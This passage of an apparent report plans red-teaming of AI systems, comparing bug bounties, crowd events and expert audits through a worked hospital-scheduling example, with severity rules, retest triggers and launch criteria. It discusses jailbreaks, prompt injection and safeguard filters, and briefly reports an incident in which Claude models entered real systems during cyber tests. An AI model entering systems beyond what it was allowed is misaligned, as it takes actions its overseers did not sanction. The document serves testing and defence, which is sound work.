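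OpenAI divides the work differently. Its safety bounty, opened in March (OpenAI, 2026), excludes jailbreaks, which the company covers in occasional private campaigns. The bounty accepts prompt injection only if the attack works at least half the time. This rule spares engineers from investigating flukes, but it would exclude an attack on Alder that works one time in ten. A criminal who sent that attack to ten members would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The insurer could pay a smaller reward for unreliable attacks instead of refusing them.

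A bounty can also include short events. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI has promised dedicated bonuses for researchers who test newly launched features during short campaigns. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI announced at the same time that specialists from the company Cathedral Systems would search for vulnerabilities alongside OpenAI's staff.

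Standing bounties produce a steady stream of reports that someone has to read. OpenAI's older security bounty rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, or about 12 a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. Clubic reports that curl, an open-source project, closed its bounty in January 2026 after receiving too many unreliable reports, some of them written with AI. If the insurer got 300 reports a month, spent half an hour on each and found 15 valid, its staff would spend ten hours reviewing reports for each valid one, before starting any repairs.

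### Dividing a hospital's budget

Suppose a hospital has an AI assistant named Rowan, which reads patients' messages in six languages and moves or cancels their appointments. One clinic has used it for three months. There is $400,000 to find out whether Rowan is ready for all the hospital's patients.

Rowan has two flaws that nobody knows about. It treats a dialysis session like any other appointment and will postpone one to the following week, which could be dangerous. About 2% of people know enough about dialysis to notice. Rowan also cancels the old appointment before it has secured the new one, so a patient who writes while the calendar system is restarting ends up with neither. Testers need 40 hours of preparation before they can start looking for the second flaw. The dialysis error corresponds to flaw A in the earlier calculation and the lost appointment to flaw B, with the same discovery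 rates.

The prices in this example are invented. An event costs $80,000 plus $600 for each participant, who tests for ten hours. An audit costs $20,000 per auditor for a 40-hour week. A real contest can cost much more. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes one with $300,000 in prize money alone.

If the hospital spends everything on an event, it can afford (400,000 − 80,000) / 600, or 533 participants. They are almost certain to find flaw A, but none of them has 40 hours, so they have no chance of finding flaw B.

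The same money pays for two auditors for ten weeks. The chance that at least one of them knows about dialysis is 1 − 0.98², or 4%. After each spends a week preparing, they have 720 hours left between them, so their chance of finding flaw B is 1 − e^(−0.72), or 51%. Their chance of finding both flaws is about 2%.

Half the money pays for 200 participants, and the other half for two auditors for five weeks. Together they have a 97% chance of finding flaw A. Each auditor still needs a full week to learn the system, which leaves only 320 hours for testing between them, so their chance of finding flaw B falls to 1 − e^(−0.32), or 27%. The chance of finding both flaws is also about 27%.

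| How the hospital spends the $400,000 | Flaw A | Flaw B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 533 participants | Over 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 auditors for 10 weeks | 4% | 51% | 2% |
| 200 participants, and 2 auditors for 5 weeks | 97% | 27% | 27% |
| The same split, with an auditors' guide for half the participants | 95% | 54% | 52% |
| 2 auditors for 8.5 weeks, and a speaker of each language for half a week | 15% | 45% | 7% |

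The simple split is the best of the first three choices for finding both flaws. Compared with spending everything on the audit, it raises the chance of finding flaw A by 93 percentage points but lowers the chance of finding flaw B by 24 points, from 51% to 27%. If missing flaw B would do more than 93/24, or about 3.9, times as much harm as missing flaw A, the hospital should choose the full audit.

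The hospital doesn't know about either flaw yet, so it has to judge which kind would hurt patients more. If a software fault could make Rowan cancel hundreds of operations, while most mistakes that patients notice would only cause inconvenience, the hospital should spend all the money on the audit. That may also be the right choice if the hospital already has a good way to learn about problems that patients can spot, such as a year of complaints in every language.

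In the fourth row, each auditor spends 20 hours writing a guide to how Rowan changes appointments. Half the participants spend five hours studying it and five testing, which adds 500 productive hours to the search for flaw B. If the guide works, the hospital gets the full audit's chance of finding flaw B and keeps most of the crowd's chance of finding flaw A. The calendar in the test copy would have to restart too.

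The last row shows what happens if the hospital thinks of languages but not of dialysis. If flaw A had been a language error, the right speaker would have had a 98% chance of finding it, and the chance of finding both flaws would have been about 44%, making six speakers a better choice than the simple split.

### A 12-week plan

The hospital uses a guide to choose the split. It reserves half the 200 places for speakers of the five languages other than English, and holds 40 people back for a second session, where they try to break the repairs. The event's fixed price covers both sessions.

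| Weeks | Task | Owner | What the next team receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Set the scope, severity rules and permissions; build a test copy with invented patients | Patient safety lead | Written rules and the test copy |
| 3–4 | Study the design, logs and complaints; write the guide | Two auditors | A map of how Rowan changes appointments; a guide for half the testers |
| 5 | Attack Rowan, and try ordinary requests | Event manager, with 160 testers | Full log and all reports, including duplicates |
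| 6 | Check the reports, rate them and group them by likely cause | A nurse and an engineer | Ranked list, with unexplained findings marked |
| 7–8 | Trace causes and look for the same causes elsewhere | Two auditors | Cause, worst consequence and a repair test for each serious flaw |
| 9–10 | Repair Rowan | Engineering lead | New version and a list of every change |
| 11 | Attack the repairs and check ordinary messages | 40 new testers, two auditors and bilingual staff | Results for each repair and language |
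| 12 | Decide whether to extend Rowan, and open a bounty | Medical director | Signed decision and a list of remaining risks |

The engineering lead doesn't make the final decision, because she would be judging her own repairs. Besides the language model, the plan covers the calendar and the staff who handle failed changes. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* criticises most AI red-teaming for focusing on flaws in individual models and overlooking how the models interact with users and their surroundings.

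The $400,000 doesn't cover the hospital's own staff. If they check 300 ordinary messages in each language in week 11 and spend three minutes on each, that alone takes 90 hours.

### Severity rules

The nurse and the engineer need rules for rating flaws before the first report arrives, so that a looming launch date doesn't influence them.

| Severity | Effect on patients | Response |
|---|---|---|
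| Critical | Could cause serious injury, or expose many patients' records | Switch off the affected function within an hour and tell the auditors that day |
| High | Changes or loses an appointment without the patient noticing | Repair within seven days, and before any wider launch |
| Medium | Makes a mistake that the patient can see and correct | Repair within 30 days |
| Low | Confuses or annoys the patient without affecting care | Repair in the next planned update |

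They can borrow two rules from the draft scale that Anthropic published for jailbreaks involving cyberattacks. Reviewers can raise a rating above the scored level, but can't lower it. They can also give a higher rating to flaws that are worse in combination. For instance, one flaw might reveal the time of a patient's operation to anyone who knows her name, and another might let anyone who knows the time cancel it. Together they would let a stranger who knows only her name cancel the operation.

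The hospital shouldn't copy the whole scale. Anthropic gives a jailbreak the lowest initial rating if it adds nothing to the tools an attacker already has, but a patient who misses dialysis because of an assistant's mistake is in danger even if other assistants make the same mistake.

Experts disagree somewhat about whether serious flaws should have shorter deadlines. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software vulnerabilities, argues that a flaw's severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it. Even if that's true, a serious flaw does more damage for each day it stays open, so the hospital should repair it first.

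### When to test again

The hospital should agree in advance which changes will trigger another test. Otherwise each one may seem too small to bother with.

| Trigger | What to test | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| A new or updated model | Old attacks, fresh attacks and ordinary messages in every language | Bounty testers and hospital staff |
| A new tool, such as ordering repeat prescriptions | How the tool works and combines with appointments, then attacks on both | Auditors, then bounty testers |
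| A new language | Attacks and ordinary messages in that language, with a smaller check of the others | Speakers of the language |
| An incident, at this hospital or elsewhere | Past logs for the same failure, then the repair | Engineers, then auditors |
| A newly published attack method | The method, adapted to Rowan and tried in every language | Bounty testers |

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives similar examples for advanced models. A developer might let customers fine-tune its model, or someone else might release a new agent framework or find a way around the model's safeguards. In the last two cases, the model can become more dangerous even if its developer changes nothing.

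Incidents at other organisations are easy to ignore. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that the company reviewed the records of its own cyber tests only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The review found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real systems.

The hospital needs a separate reserve for retests. At these prices, bringing both auditors back for a week costs $40,000.

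### Signs that the plan is failing

Duplicate reports are useful during an event, but the hospital should worry if bounty testers keep reporting flaws it already knows about. It may be paying for reports without fixing the flaws. If it has made repairs and the reports continue, the repairs probably missed the underlying cause. If the crowd is submitting duplicates because it has run out of ideas, the hospital should recruit different people before paying the same ones for more time.

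Findings without a known cause are another warning sign. Suppose the event produces 30 serious reports and the auditors can explain only 12 by the end of week 8. If repairs began then, the engineers would have to guess at the causes of the other 18, so the hospital should give the auditors more time first.

Tests that use only old attacks can make a weak repair look strong. Anthropic reported that its new filter for Fable 5 blocked the technique in Amazon's report over 99% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how well the filter handles other techniques, so CAISI's tests of the safeguards were also needed. The filter also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding. In Rowan's case, only the check of ordinary messages would reveal such a side effect.

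The two methods can also run without either team using the other's findings. If the auditors receive only a slide with the event's total of 48 flaws, they can't see that several occurred while the calendar was restarting. In week 8, the hospital should ask the auditors which of their findings began with a tester's report and, if they can't name one, have someone check whether they opened the log.

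### When to stop

The medical director extends Rowan to all patients only if it meets these conditions.

- No critical or high flaw remains open, and the auditors have explained the cause of each one that the engineers closed.
- The auditors and the 40 new testers have tried fresh attacks on every serious repair without getting past it, and have found no new critical or high flaw.
- The Good–Turing estimate from the main event is below 5%, whether the judges group similar reports strictly or loosely. With 200 valid reports, at most nine flaws can appear only once.
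- Staff have checked 300 randomly chosen ordinary messages in each language on the repaired version and found no harmful change to an appointment.
- The auditors have listed the parts of Rowan they didn't examine, and the director has accepted those gaps in writing.

The director's decision should include a structured argument for launching as well as the results. Safety engineers call this a safety case, and AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents an example for safeguards against misuse. If Rowan fails a condition in one language, the hospital can launch it in the others and have staff handle messages in the failed language.

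Meeting every condition still leaves considerable risk. By the rule of three, if 300 messages in a language produce no harmful errors, the rate of such errors is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. If patients send 500 messages a month in Arabic, up to five could still lead to a harmful change.

Flaws like B are a bigger worry. Suppose the director thought before the tests that there was a 50% chance Rowan had such a flaw. With the simple split, the testers would miss it 73% of the time, so a clean result should lower her estimate only to 0.73 / (0.73 + 1), or about 42%. Even if the guide worked as well as the hospital hoped, a clean result would leave her estimate at about 31%.

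She can limit the damage without finding the cause. A program can check every hour for appointments that Rowan has cancelled without booking a replacement, and alert staff unless the patient asked only to cancel. That would protect most patients from flaw B, but not a dialysis patient whose session Rowan has moved to the following week.
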